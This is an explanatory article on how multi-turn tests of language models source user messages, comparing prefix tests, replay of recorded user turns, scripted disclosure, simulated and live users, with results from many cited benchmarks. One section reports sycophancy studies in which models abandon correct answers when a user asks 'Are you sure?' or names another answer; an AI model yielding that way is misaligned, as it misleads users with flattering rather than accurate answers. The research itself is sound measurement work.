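# Replayed User Turns and Live Interaction in Multi-Turn Evaluation of Language Models

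## Where the user's messages come from in a multi-turn test

A multi-turn test measures how well a language model copes with a conversation instead of a single question. The model replies to a series of user messages, and an evaluator scores some or all of the replies. In everyday use, people often ask for something, read the reply, and then correct it, add a condition they had forgotten or ask about a detail. Results from single questions don't fully show how well a model handles this. In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models the same queries as separate questions and as parts of one conversation, and every model scored lower on average in the conversation. GPT-4 lost 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, while one version of Llama 2, which had done fairly well on the separate questions, lost 2.08.

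A multi-turn test needs a source for the user's messages, but a user's second message normally depends on the model's first reply. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives some examples: a clarifying question can bring out a requirement the user had left unstated, a tutor's intervention changes what the student writes next, and a suggested bug fix leads to new error messages. The survey formally describes the next message as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the conversation so far and the latest reply. A recorded conversation contains one such draw, made after a reply that did not come from the model being tested.

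### Notation and an example

Let uₜ be the user's message at turn t and aₜ the reply of the target model, the model under test. An asterisk marks anything recorded, so a recorded three-turn conversation is u₁∗, a₁∗, u₂∗, a₂∗, u₃∗, a₃∗. The recorded replies come from a source model, which may be another language model, a person or an earlier run of the target model.

Suppose a user says six people are coming to dinner and asks for two ideas for a main course (u₁∗). The source model suggests mushroom risotto and baked salmon (a₁∗). The user chooses the second, adds that her sister does not eat fish, and asks what her sister could have instead (u₂∗). The source model suggests a small portion of the risotto (a₂∗), and the user asks for a shopping list for both dishes (u₃∗). An evaluator keeps this conversation as a test item, with the criterion that the list in the last reply must cover salmon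 for five and risotto for one. Now suppose the target model would have answered u₁∗ with lentil pie and roast chicken.

### The procedures

In a **prefix test**, the evaluator gives the target model u₁∗, a₁∗, u₂∗, a₂∗ and u₃∗ all at once and scores only the new reply, a₃. The dinner conversation stays coherent, and the criterion applies because there are two dishes to shop for. But the target model has to work from a menu it would not have proposed, and the test never scores its own suggestion of chicken, which would have spared the sister any trouble. This kind of history is called "borrowed", or "off-policy" in the technical literature. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) write the result as Q(c | H), the quality of candidate model c given an outside history H. They argue that this is a different quantity from the model's ability to carry a conversation from its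 start.

**User-turn replay** keeps only the user's messages from the recording. The evaluator sends u₁∗, waits for a₁, sends u₂∗, waits for a₂, and so on, and scores the final reply or all of them. The history now contains the target model's own replies ("on-policy" history), including their good ideas and mistakes. In the example, however, the model offers pie and chicken, and the next recorded message says that the user wants the second dish but is worried about fish. A sensible model replies that the sister can eat the chicken like everyone else. The next recorded message asks for a shopping list for both dishes, although only one is left, and the criterion requires salmon. The model fails for reasons that have little to do with its skill. An invalid turn is a recorded message that no longer makes sense after the target model's replies, or no longer has the same right answer.

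This is the central dilemma of recorded tests, and some designers have chosen replay while others have chosen the prefix test. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) chose the prefix test for *Audio MultiChallenge*, a test of spoken conversation from the company Scale AI. They rejected replay because even a slight divergence in the first reply can make later recorded questions and their scoring criteria invalid. They also see an advantage in giving every model an identical context. This makes the test more repeatable, but it is less clearly fair, since the borrowed replies may be closer to one model's habits than to another's.

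In **fixed disclosure**, the evaluator lists the facts that the user must reveal and puts each into a template at a set turn, so the messages never refer to the model's replies. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of several alternatives to a responsive user. For the dinner, the messages might be that six people are coming and the host wants a main course, then that one guest does not eat fish, then that the host would like a shopping list for the whole meal. These messages make equal sense whether the model suggests salmon, chicken or pie. The target model writes all the replies in the history, but the user never chooses a dish or answers if the model asks how much time there is to cook.

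With a **simulated user**, a second program writes each uₜ₊₁ after reading aₜ. Today this program is usually a language model with a goal and some instructions that the target model cannot see. It might play a host who wants a simple meal and a shopping list at the end, and whose sister avoids fish. If the target model suggests chicken, the simulated user can accept and ask for the list. The exchange makes sense, but the sister's diet may never come up, and then the item can't test whether the target model remembers it. Designers therefore constrain simulated users to varying degrees, some with a general instruction and some with a schedule of what to reveal when.

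A **live user** is a person in the same position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models at once and vote for the one they prefer, with no prepared criterion. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. Tests with simulated or live users are both forms of interactive evaluation, in which every user message after the first responds to the target model's last reply.

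| Procedure | What the target model sees before its third reply | Who wrote the earlier replies | What the evaluator usually scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix test | u₁∗, a₁∗, u₂∗, a₂∗, u₃∗ | Source model | The next reply only |
| User-turn replay | u₁∗, a₁, u₂∗, a₂, u₃∗ | Target model | The last reply or every reply |
| Fixed disclosure | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃, with each u from a template | Target model | The last reply |
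| Simulated user | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃, with each later u from a program that has read the replies | Target model | The last reply, the whole conversation or its outcome |
| Live user | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃, with each u from a person | Target model | A person's preference or the outcome |

### Validity, reproducibility and cost

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects how well the target model would do with real users in the situations the test represents. An invalid turn reduces validity, but a test with no invalid turns can still have low validity if the borrowed history is unlike anything the model would produce or the simulated user is unlike a person.

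Reproducibility is how closely the score from a second run of the same test on the same model matches the first. In a prefix test the input is identical each time, so only the model's randomness in choosing words can change the result. Under replay, that randomness also changes the conversation history from the second turn on, and a simulated user adds its own randomness.

Tests differ in how much money, computing and human work they take to build and run. With a recorded conversation of three turns, the target model generates one reply in a prefix test and three under replay. Simulating the user with a language model takes further model calls to write the user's turns, and a live user takes a person's time. Tests with recorded conversations need few resources to run, but the recordings can take a lot of work to make. Gosai and colleagues recorded 47 speakers to obtain 452 conversations.

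### Where well-known benchmarks fall

The name of a benchmark (a standard set of test items for comparing models) does not reliably indicate its procedure. MT-Bench, introduced by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, uses user-turn replay. It has 80 hand-written questions of two turns each, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. The tested model writes both replies. Its designers largely avoided invalid turns by writing second messages that suit almost any first reply. For example, after a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, the second message asks the model to rewrite its response with every sentence starting with the letter A. In a mathematics item, the first question asks for the value of a function at one point and the second asks where the function is zero, so the second answer does not depend on the model's first reply.

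MT-Eval, from early 2024, extended some of these conversations by three turns, each a question about the assistant's previous response. It too can use the tested model's own replies as the conversation history, but a changed reply is much more likely to disrupt a question that refers back to it.

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a prefix test. GPT-4 generated the conversations, and human annotators selected 1,388 of them. At each turn the tested model receives the curated history, which Bai and colleagues call the "golden context", and writes one reply. Another model grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest grade becomes the score for the whole conversation. Bai and colleagues also tried letting a model build its own history, but early errors accumulated and the dialogue lost coherence, so they kept the golden context. They acknowledge that on some tasks models pick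 up the style and answer pattern of the curated replies, which makes later turns look better than they are.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) also scores a single reply at the end of a recorded history, here of up to ten turns. For each of the 273 conversations, a program picked one of six leading models at random to play the assistant, and human annotators then edited the result. An item was accepted only if at least three of the six models failed it. A yes-or-no question decides the score. In one item, a user mentions early on that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, and the question is whether any recipe in the final reply contains nuts. This is a good test of whether a model can use a detail from a long conversation, but it cannot measure whether the model would have asked about allergies in the first place.

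HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025, also uses fixed user messages. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes the company's description of the task as "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message". Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each of the 5,000 conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language-model pipeline generated most of these conversations, so the user messages are largely synthetic.

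Among the pre-2025 benchmarks covered here, only *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is interactive. It tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent, and writes each message after the agent's latest one. The agent can look up and change records in a database that the customer cannot see. The agent succeeds if the final state of the database is correct and its messages contained the required information, such as the amount of a refund. The evaluator does not grade the wording of the conversation. Grading by the final state works because the customer's instructions allow only one correct outcome, however the conversation goes.

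Two runs of the same task can take different paths, so Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed. If c of a task's n runs succeed, they estimate this chance by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n, then average the estimates over tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

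Surveys often divide the field more coarsely. Li and colleagues place MT-Bench and MT-Bench-101 together under "static" evaluation, and Chen and colleagues mark both, along with MultiChallenge, as not reactive. These labels are correct in that no user responds to the tested model, but they don't distinguish benchmarks by who wrote the earlier replies, which is where MT-Bench and MT-Bench-101 differ. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, come closer to the scheme used here, with separate groups for fixed conversation logs, pre-written sequences of user messages, and simulated users. Their own benchmark is a mixed case. A script of changing topics and constraints determines what the user asks for, but the model's performance determines how long the conversation lasts, since it ends after three failures in a row.

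### Two meanings of "static"

The word "static" has two meanings, which can mislead readers. Li and colleagues use it for conversations fixed in advance, as do Yao and colleagues when they discuss older dialogue tests. In tests of programming ability, it often means one fully specified question and one attempt at an answer, with no conversation.

Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, use the term in the programming sense. They tested 10 models on full problem statements from three coding benchmarks. For the interactive version, they cut each statement to a one-sentence summary, which removed details needed for a solution. A simulated user with access to the full statement and a correct solution then commented on the model's attempts for up to five rounds. The comments took one of four forms, from a single sentence to direct corrections of the code.

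The order of the models changed, and on one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, some moved four places. Pan and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings on a scale from 0 (the same order) to 1 (the reverse order). For direct code corrections, the distance from the single-question ranking was between 0.222 and 0.346. The strongest models mostly stayed near the top, and the weaker ones moved more.

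These results are good evidence that a single complete question is a poor substitute for interactive coding. They do not by themselves show that replay fails, because neither version replayed a recorded user message. The two versions also differed in several ways: how much the model knew at the start, how many attempts it had, and whether it received help from someone who had the answer. The help mattered a good deal, since on the APPS benchmark the models passed an average of 33.5% of test cases with the full statement and 42.8% with the short summary and code corrections. A model could therefore rise in the ranking because it uses hints well, and it might also use recorded hints well.

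To test replay, an experimenter would have to save the user's comments from a session with one model, send them unchanged to another model, and compare the result with a session in which the user writes new responses. Replay could well cause problems in this setting, because a correction to a particular line of code may mean nothing when applied to a different program. A request to handle one more kind of input would probably still make sense.

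## How a recorded user turn stops fitting the conversation

The most detailed count of invalid turns comes from an older field, conversational question answering, in which a system reads a passage and answers a series of connected questions about it. The systems researchers tested around 2020 were much smaller than today's assistants, and most could only copy part of the passage or reply that it contained no answer. But their evaluators already had to choose between recorded and fresh replies, and the short answers make it easy to see where a conversation went wrong.

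The two main datasets, CoQA and QuAC, consist of conversations between two people. In QuAC, one person asked questions without seeing the passage, and the other answered by selecting text from it. In the standard test, a system received each recorded question along with the human answers to the earlier ones. Evaluators scored the system's answer with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely its words match the recorded answer. Missing and extra words both lower the score.

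In *Do not let the history haunt you*, Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) gave the SDNet system its own earlier answers instead of the human ones, and its F1 on CoQA fell from 76.0 to 71.6. In one example, a girl goes into the woods with her dog. The recorded questions are how the girl felt, "How about the dog?" and "How did he feel?" SDNet answered "little" to the question about the dog, when the dog was acting very interested. It answered "How did he feel?" correctly when its history contained the human answer about the dog, but with its own answer there, it replied that he was thinking of turning back, which is how the girl felt.

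The last question still made sense, so this is an ordinary mistake that affects later turns. A test should count it, because a system in real use would also have to continue the conversation after its own mistakes. The case is different if the system's answer leaves the next recorded question with nothing to refer to.

### The same conversation with three histories

A team at Princeton University, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, separated these two problems. They begin with a live conversation. Let P be the passage, H the human questioner and M the system, and read "~" as "is drawn from". In the notation used earlier, with u for a question and a for an answer, each turn has two steps:

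uₜ ~ H(u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

aₜ ~ M(P, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The questioner reads the conversation so far and asks something, and the system answers from the passage and the conversation. The standard test, which uses the recorded or "gold" history, has only one step:

aₜ ~ M(P, u₁∗, a₁∗, …, uₜ₋₁∗, aₜ₋₁∗, uₜ∗)

This is a prefix test at every turn. If the system's own answers take the place of the human ones, the test becomes user-turn replay:

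aₜ ~ M(P, u₁∗, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁∗, aₜ₋₁, uₜ∗)

Neither test lets the questioner respond to the model's answers, so under replay uₜ∗ follows answers its author never saw. Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci (2021), in *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering*, recommended replay for chatbots that have to work without supervision, but they also expected a wrong answer to affect the user's next question, which a fixed dataset cannot show.

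### How often questions broke, and why

To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues examined 100 QuAC conversations, replacing the human answers with those of ExCorD, the best system on the dataset at the time. The replacement made 23% of the questions invalid, or around 170 questions, since QuAC conversations have about seven each. If the count includes opening questions, which have no earlier answers to depend on, the rate among later questions is about 27%.

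The largest group, 44.0% of the invalid questions, contained a pronoun or phrase that no longer referred to anything. One questioner asked for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, and the human answered "Punch in the Face". ExCorD instead replied that the passage gave no answer, so the "it" in the next recorded question, "How did it fare?", had no song to refer to.

Another 39.1% did not follow from the conversation, even though every word was clear. When a questioner asked whether Billy Graham succeeded in becoming a chaplain, the human answer mentioned that he had caught mumps. ExCorD's answer began with his recuperation in Florida and left out the mumps. The next recorded question was whether he retired after his mumps diagnosis. A system could still look this up in the passage, but a real user who had read only ExCorD's answer would have no reason to ask.

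In the remaining 16.9%, the question still made sense but its right answer had changed. One questioner asked whether an article about the band Testament had any other interesting aspects. The human answer was that Steve Di Giorgio had returned to the band, while ExCorD answered that the bassist Greg Christian had left it. Both are line-up changes, so the next question, "What happened following this change in crew?", fits either one, but the answer key covers only what happened after Di Giorgio's return. This is probably the most troublesome case for an evaluator, because the transcript reads well and the system appears to get the answer wrong.

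Li and colleagues found that the system's mistakes caused only about half of the unresolved references. In 39.8% of cases, the system had answered the previous question incorrectly, and in 9.5% it had wrongly said that there was no answer. In another 37.0%, the previous question was open-ended and the system had given a different answer that was also correct. In the remaining 13.6%, the human answer was longer than the system's, and the next question referred to the extra part.

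Better models therefore won't eliminate the problem. A model that never makes a mistake can still suggest roast chicken where the recording has salmon. Current assistants make fewer errors on questions like QuAC's, which should reduce breaks. But people also ask them for plans, drafts and programs, which have far more good answers, so any two models are likely to differ. The 23% figure comes from one system and one dataset, and it's hard to say whether the rate for a current model would be higher or lower.

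### What happened to scores and rankings

Li and colleagues also ran a live version, in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk talked to four systems about 100 QuAC passages. The workers asked 8 to 12 questions per conversation without seeing the passage, then read the passage and marked the answers. Two more people checked each answer, and the majority decided the final mark. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs.

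The systems other than ExCorD were a simple model based on the language model BERT, which took the last two turns as input; GraphFlow, which explicitly modelled links between the question, the history and the passage; and HAM, which learned which earlier turns to give the most weight.

| How Li and colleagues tested the systems | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers in the history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
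| System's own answers in the history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Own answers, with rewritten questions (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Live conversations (% of answers correct) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

The percentages in the last row are higher partly because a person can accept any correct answer, while F1 gives credit only to answers that resemble the recorded ones. The order of the systems is more informative. GraphFlow scored higher than BERT in the standard test but lower in live conversations. ExCorD's lead over HAM, 2.3 points in the standard test, almost vanished in live conversations. Replay, even with its invalid questions, also ranked BERT above GraphFlow.

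The reversal is weaker evidence against the standard test than it appears. It concerns one pair of systems that were 1.6 points apart, and GraphFlow still beat BERT in live conversations on questions that the passage could answer, by 83.2% to 75.9%. BERT was better at recognising questions that the passage could not answer, catching 95.2% of them against GraphFlow's 72.5%. What people ask depends on the system they are talking to, and they asked BERT more of these unanswerable questions (34.6% of the total, against 20.6% for GraphFlow). If BERT had faced the same share as GraphFlow, with the same accuracy on each kind of question, it would have scored about 80% and finished last.

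All four systems lost F1 when their own answers replaced the human ones, from 6.5 points for ExCorD to 15.3 for GraphFlow. Siblini and colleagues found a cause for these losses other than invalid questions. They tested two systems that marked earlier answers in the passage. Under replay, one fell from 63.4 to 53.5 and the other from 64.4 to 54.2, roughly the level of a plain BERT system that saw no history.

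The human answers had helped these systems by showing them which text to avoid. People rarely ask for the same information twice, so text that has already served as an answer is unlikely to be the next one. To test this, Siblini and colleagues marked the correct answer to the current question as if it had already come up, and the first system's F1 dropped to 41.7. A chatbot in real use has no human answers to rely on in this way. Part of the loss under replay therefore comes from removing an unfair advantage and part from mistakes like SDNet's about the dog, so the size of the loss does not show how many questions no longer fit the conversation.

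### Repairing the question

Li and colleagues tried to keep replay but fix the broken questions automatically. Their method handles unresolved references, the largest group, with a coreference program, which works out what each pronoun or phrase in a text refers to.

For each recorded question, the method prepares two versions of the conversation so far, one with the human answers and one with the system's. Each includes some background text, the last few turns and the question. The coreference program processes both versions and lists what the expressions in the question refer to, leaving out proper names because they can be understood without the history. The method flags the question as invalid if the two lists differ in length or if any two corresponding entries share no words.

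The test for whether the system's answer matches the human one is deliberately loose. In one conversation, the human answer to "Who is at the door?" is an elderly Chinese lady and a little boy, while the system mentions only the lady. The two answers share several words, so they count as a match, and the next question, "Is she carrying something?", stays the same.

When the method flags a question, it replaces the pronoun or phrase with the name from the human version. For example, "How did it fare?" would become "How did Punch in the Face fare?" The system answers the rewritten question, which also replaces the original in the history for later turns.

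Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations by hand. The method flagged 72% of the invalid questions (its recall), and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid (its precision). Many false alarms were harmless, such as replacing "he" with the name of the person the whole passage is about. The method correctly rewrote 68% of the questions it was right to flag, so it found and repaired about half of all the invalid questions. Most of the bad rewrites were ungrammatical. For example, "Did they arrest him for doing this?" became "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

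As the table shows, the repair hardly changed F1 and left the systems in the same order as plain replay. Li and colleagues also checked, for every passage and every pair of systems, whether each automatic method gave the same winner as the live conversations. Replay with rewritten questions matched the live result most often for most pairs, though plain replay did better when GraphFlow was compared with HAM or ExCorD. No automatic method reached 70% agreement on any pair, and guessing would give about 50%. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each system had only three or four live conversations per passage.

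Replacing invalid questions with versions that people had written to stand alone worked less well for most pairs. These versions were longer and included extra facts. In a conversation about a cricketer, the stand-alone version of "Did he go on to any other notable matches?" added his name and the words "besides on 9 November 2009", which confused the system.

Even a perfect version of this repair couldn't fix the question about Graham's mumps, where "he" is clear but nobody has mentioned mumps. It also gives information away, because a system that failed to find Frenzal Rhomb's first song learns the title from the rewritten question. A current language model would surely write better questions than the 2021 method, but the more freely it changes the user's messages, the closer it comes to being a simulated user.

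A repair can also change the assistant's reply to fit the next user message. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) does this to produce training data from existing chats. It rewrites the user's messages in a new style and generates new replies. A judge model then checks whether each reply plausibly leads to the next message in the original chat, and if it doesn't, a model revises the reply up to two times. This is reasonable for training data, but an evaluator can't revise the target model's reply, because that reply is what is being tested.

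### How small risks add up

Even a low rate of recorded messages that do not fit can affect many conversations. If each recorded message after the first has a probability p of not fitting, independently of the others, a conversation with n such messages has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one that does not fit. At a 5% risk per message, that chance is about 40% with 10 such messages and about 64% with 20. For 90% of conversations with 10 such messages to have none that fail to fit, the risk per message would have to be about 1%.

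An invalid message can also affect the turns after it. In the ten-turn example, only 5% of messages are invalid, but about 24% of all messages come at or after the first invalid one. After that message, the history contains an exchange that no real user would have had, and the model may have apologised, guessed at what the user meant or changed its plan in response. For a test that scores only the final reply, the more relevant figure is the 40% of conversations that contain at least one invalid message.

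Real breaks are not independent. If the questioner had gone on to ask who wrote Frenzal Rhomb's song and when it came out, all of these questions would have failed together. At the same average rate, clustering means fewer conversations break, but each broken conversation has more broken turns. A conversation can also recover when the user moves on to a new topic. The formula is best used as a rough guide to how quickly the risk grows with length.

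The evaluator could stop scoring at the first user turn that no longer fits, but someone would have to find that turn, and the models that differ most from the source model would have the fewest replies scored. A prefix test avoids invalid turns, but Chen and colleagues found that a history recorded with another model can change whether a current model passes.

### User turns that fit any reply

Designers can also prevent breaks by writing user messages that suit almost any reply, as in MT-Bench and fixed disclosure. A new question on another topic is safest. New facts about the user are nearly as safe, and later questions can refer back to them. Requests about a whole reply, such as "make it shorter", work if the reply has something to shorten.

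The question "Are you sure?" fits almost any answer, and researchers often use messages like it to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this question alone made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

The best response to "Are you sure?" depends on the answer before it. A model that was right should stand by its answer, and one that was wrong should reconsider. The evaluator therefore has to know whether the first answer was right and report the two cases separately. Models also get different questions right, so their rates of giving in may be based on different questions. In one comparison by Gupta and colleagues, a change in the prompt raised a small model's rate of giving in by 14.3 percentage points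 on the 42 questions it had first answered correctly. On the 36 of these that a second model had also got right, the increase was 19.0 points.

The wording of an objection also makes a large difference. Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark with scripted objections, using three small open models. Some of its objections only say that the model is wrong, while others propose a particular answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. An objection that names an answer also depends on the model's reply again, because "I think the answer is C" is not an objection if the model has just said C.

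The position of an instruction can also matter. The prompt change in the comparison above moved an instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question. On the 36 shared questions, this raised the rate at which one model gave in by 19.0 points and lowered the other's by 7.8. A scripted objection gives every model the same challenge, but the results may depend as much on the script as on the models.

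Messages that ignore the reply are also a poor test of how a model handles a user's reaction to it. A user who changes the subject never points out a mistake or says that the explanation was confusing, so the test can't show whether the model would have fixed the mistake or explained more clearly. Jia and colleagues also point out that fixed sequences of questions take a lot of work to write and become less useful as developers tune their models to them.

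### Clarifying questions, refusals and finished tasks

The systems in the QuAC study could only quote the passage or say that it had no answer. Current assistants can depart from a recording in many more ways. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) sorts replies into several types, including complete attempts at an answer, a single clarifying question, several questions at once, general discussion and refusals. If the source model attempted an answer, the user's next message will usually assume that an answer was given.

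Suppose the target model sensibly responds to the dinner request by asking how much time there is to cook. The recorded user replies that she would like the second dish and that her sister doesn't eat fish. The model hasn't suggested any dishes, and it still doesn't know how much time there is. It can look stubborn by asking again or careless by guessing. A model that had named two dishes would have had an easier conversation. Replay can therefore penalise models for asking questions, even ones a real user would gladly answer.

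Researchers on search systems ran into this problem before current assistants existed. *Conversational Search* (2020), a report from a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, proposed testing each turn with a fixed history. It listed clarifying questions as an unsolved difficulty, because they can take many forms and writing particular ones into a benchmark seemed artificial. The report also warned that a history containing ideal responses makes it hard to see whether a system can recover from its own failures. Some systems of the time chose their clarifying questions from a prepared list, which makes the answers easier to prepare. However, *Exploiting Simulated User Feedback for Conversational Search* (2023) describes this approach as limited to conversations planned in advance.

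*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, removes a requirement from a programming task and stores it in a table with the kind of question that should reveal it. The agent chooses what to ask, and the user responds with a prepared answer. If the agent asks about order, for example, the user replies "Sort it descending." The wording is the same for every model, but the user's message depends on the model's last reply, so this is a simple form of simulated user.

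A recorded user turn can stop fitting the conversation when one model refuses a request and the other doesn't. If the target model refuses, the next recorded message may ask for changes to a text that doesn't exist. If the source model refused, the recorded user may argue with a refusal that the target model never made.

A recorded user turn can also stop fitting because the model has already done what the turn asks for. Suppose the model's first reply suggests two dishes, gives an alternative for anyone who avoids fish, and includes a full shopping list. The recorded user then says that her sister avoids fish and asks for a shopping list. The model could reasonably refer back to its first reply, but it would then fail a criterion that requires a shopping list in its last reply.

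These problems are worse for coding agents, which change files as well as write messages. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who scolds an agent for committing a code change (saving it to the project's history) too early. Another agent might not have committed anything, and the recorded complaint would then be about something it had not done.

*SWE-Together* (2026) tries to prevent this by attaching conditions to the user's recorded messages, so that a simulated user sends each one only when the situation calls for it. Kim and colleagues tested this simulated user on 89 recorded coding sessions. They replayed each session twice, once with an agent told to repeat the actions the original user had objected to and once with an agent told to avoid them. When an agent departed from the recorded session, the simulated user had no message that fitted, and it mostly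 accepted the agent's work or told it to carry on. This happened at least once in 96.1% of the 178 replays, based on labels from a language model. One such turn in a long session was enough to count, so the share of turns without a suitable message was probably much lower.

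## How a borrowed history changes scores and rankings

A prefix test avoids invalid turns, but its score can still be misleading because the target model continues a conversation that another model began. In the dinner example, the target model has to work from the source model's menu. If the source model had also asked how much time there was to cook, the history would include the answer even if the target model would not have asked. If the source model had suggested fish for the sister again, the target model would start with a mistake it might never have made.

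### What a model takes over from earlier replies

Errors in a history tend to lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment with long tasks in which researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the history. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models were no less affected, at least among models that answer without reasoning first.

Wrong replies earlier in a conversation can change which problems a model is most likely to solve. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models 50 times on each problem, with and without such replies, and compared the two sets of results using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how similarly the two sets rank the problems. For the small open model Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was 0.30 after two wrong replies, 0.07 after five and about zero after ten, when the problems it usually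 solved without wrong replies were no longer the ones it was most likely to solve. The correlation varies widely between models. On another set of problems, it was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro after two wrong replies.

A good history can also make a model look better than it is, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged about the golden context in MT-Bench-101. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of assistants that call software functions during a conversation, warns that this can also happen when a model learns the order of function calls from the reference replies in its history.

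Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that models also adopt working habits from another model's record. They tested agents on series of connected tasks, such as buying several products that have to work together. One model completed the first tasks, and another continued from its full record. In one shopping example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B searched with short product names and bought the wrong item when it continued from its own record. When it continued from the record of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote more detailed searches and bought the right one. Both records contained the same correct earlier purchases.

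The large model also changed when it took over the small model's record. It mentioned the budget and checked its choices much less than usual, almost as seldom as the small model. Across all the tasks and pairs of models, the change in a model's score had a correlation of 0.93 with how much better or worse the model that produced the record was. The correlation was still 0.91 when Choi and colleagues kept only the runs in which both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks, so a better record of past results can't be the whole explanation. However, these records included the first model's written reasoning, which recorded chats usually leave out, and fewer habits carried over when Choi and colleagues removed it.

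The effect should be weaker when the last request depends little on what came before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that 36.4% of user turns in a sample of real multi-turn conversations could stand alone. Replacing all the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often made no difference to the quality of the answer. OpenAI has also measured only a small effect from borrowed prefixes. But benchmark designers often deliberately choose final requests that depend on the rest of the conversation.

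### Similar averages, different verdicts

Chen and colleagues compared four procedures on the same 200 cases from TurnFlow. Each TurnFlow scenario ends with a request that the model should judge against everything the user has said. In one, the owner of a small bakery has two part-time employees and takes in about $8,000 a month. A modest arrangement with a coffee shop grows to include daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, and the owner finally asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model has to point out that the bakery can't manage all this.

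The pass rate was 32.5% (65 passes) in the prefix test, 35.0% (70) under replay and 36.5% (73) with a simulated user. Differences this small could well be chance. The rate was higher under fixed disclosure, at 43.5% (87). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the templates, which state every fact plainly and on schedule, while the simulated user sometimes rephrases a fact, leaves it out or mentions it at a different point. By this account, fixed disclosure was an easier test, and its higher score isn't evidence that it was more realistic.

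An evaluator might conclude from the first three averages that the origin of the history hardly matters, so Chen and colleagues looked at individual verdicts. They picked scenarios on which two models had received opposite verdicts with the simulated user, then gave one model (the target) material from the other's conversation (the source). Some runs used only the user's messages, as in replay, and others used the whole conversation up to the final reply, as in a prefix test. For comparison, they gave models material from their own earlier conversations.

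| Material given to the target model | Target's fail became a pass | Target's pass became a fail | Verdict changed with the model's own material |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole conversation up to the final reply | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a recorded conversation is tied to the model that took part in it. One scenario shows how this could happen. A gym owner who wants a simple booking page keeps adding features. One model objected that the owner was now describing a full billing platform, while another called a new feature a natural next step. If the owner then asks to finish everything in a weekend, it is much easier for a model to say no when the conversation history already includes the objection.

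The percentages alone don't prove this, though. Because the two models in each pair had opposite verdicts, any change in the target's verdict counts as a move towards the source's. If the history had no influence and each verdict were a new draw with a 36.5% chance of a pass, 36.5% of fails would become passes and 63.5% of passes would become fails. The figures for user messages alone, 45.8% and 54.2%, are not far from these. With a whole borrowed conversation, 62.5% of fails became passes, which is harder to explain as chance, although a scenario that the source passed is probably easier than average.

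The argument therefore depends on the runs with a model's own material. They show that a model rarely changes its verdict when it writes new replies to the same user messages, which rules out randomness in the target model as the main cause. But they don't show how often the verdict would change if the same model had a new conversation with the simulated user, who might word things differently or reveal a fact later. If it changed in 30% of cases, much of the effect of borrowed user messages would come from the messages being different, regardless of which model had prompted them. Chen and colleagues did not include this comparison.

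They also don't give the number of pairs. All four percentages for borrowed material match whole numbers of changes out of 48 (22, 26, 30 and 29), so 48 pairs in each direction is a plausible guess. Each percentage would then be uncertain by about 14 points either way. The 3.6% could be a single change in 28 runs. Even with numbers this small, changes are clearly more common with borrowed material than in the comparison runs, but it's uncertain whether a whole conversation has more influence than the user's messages alone.

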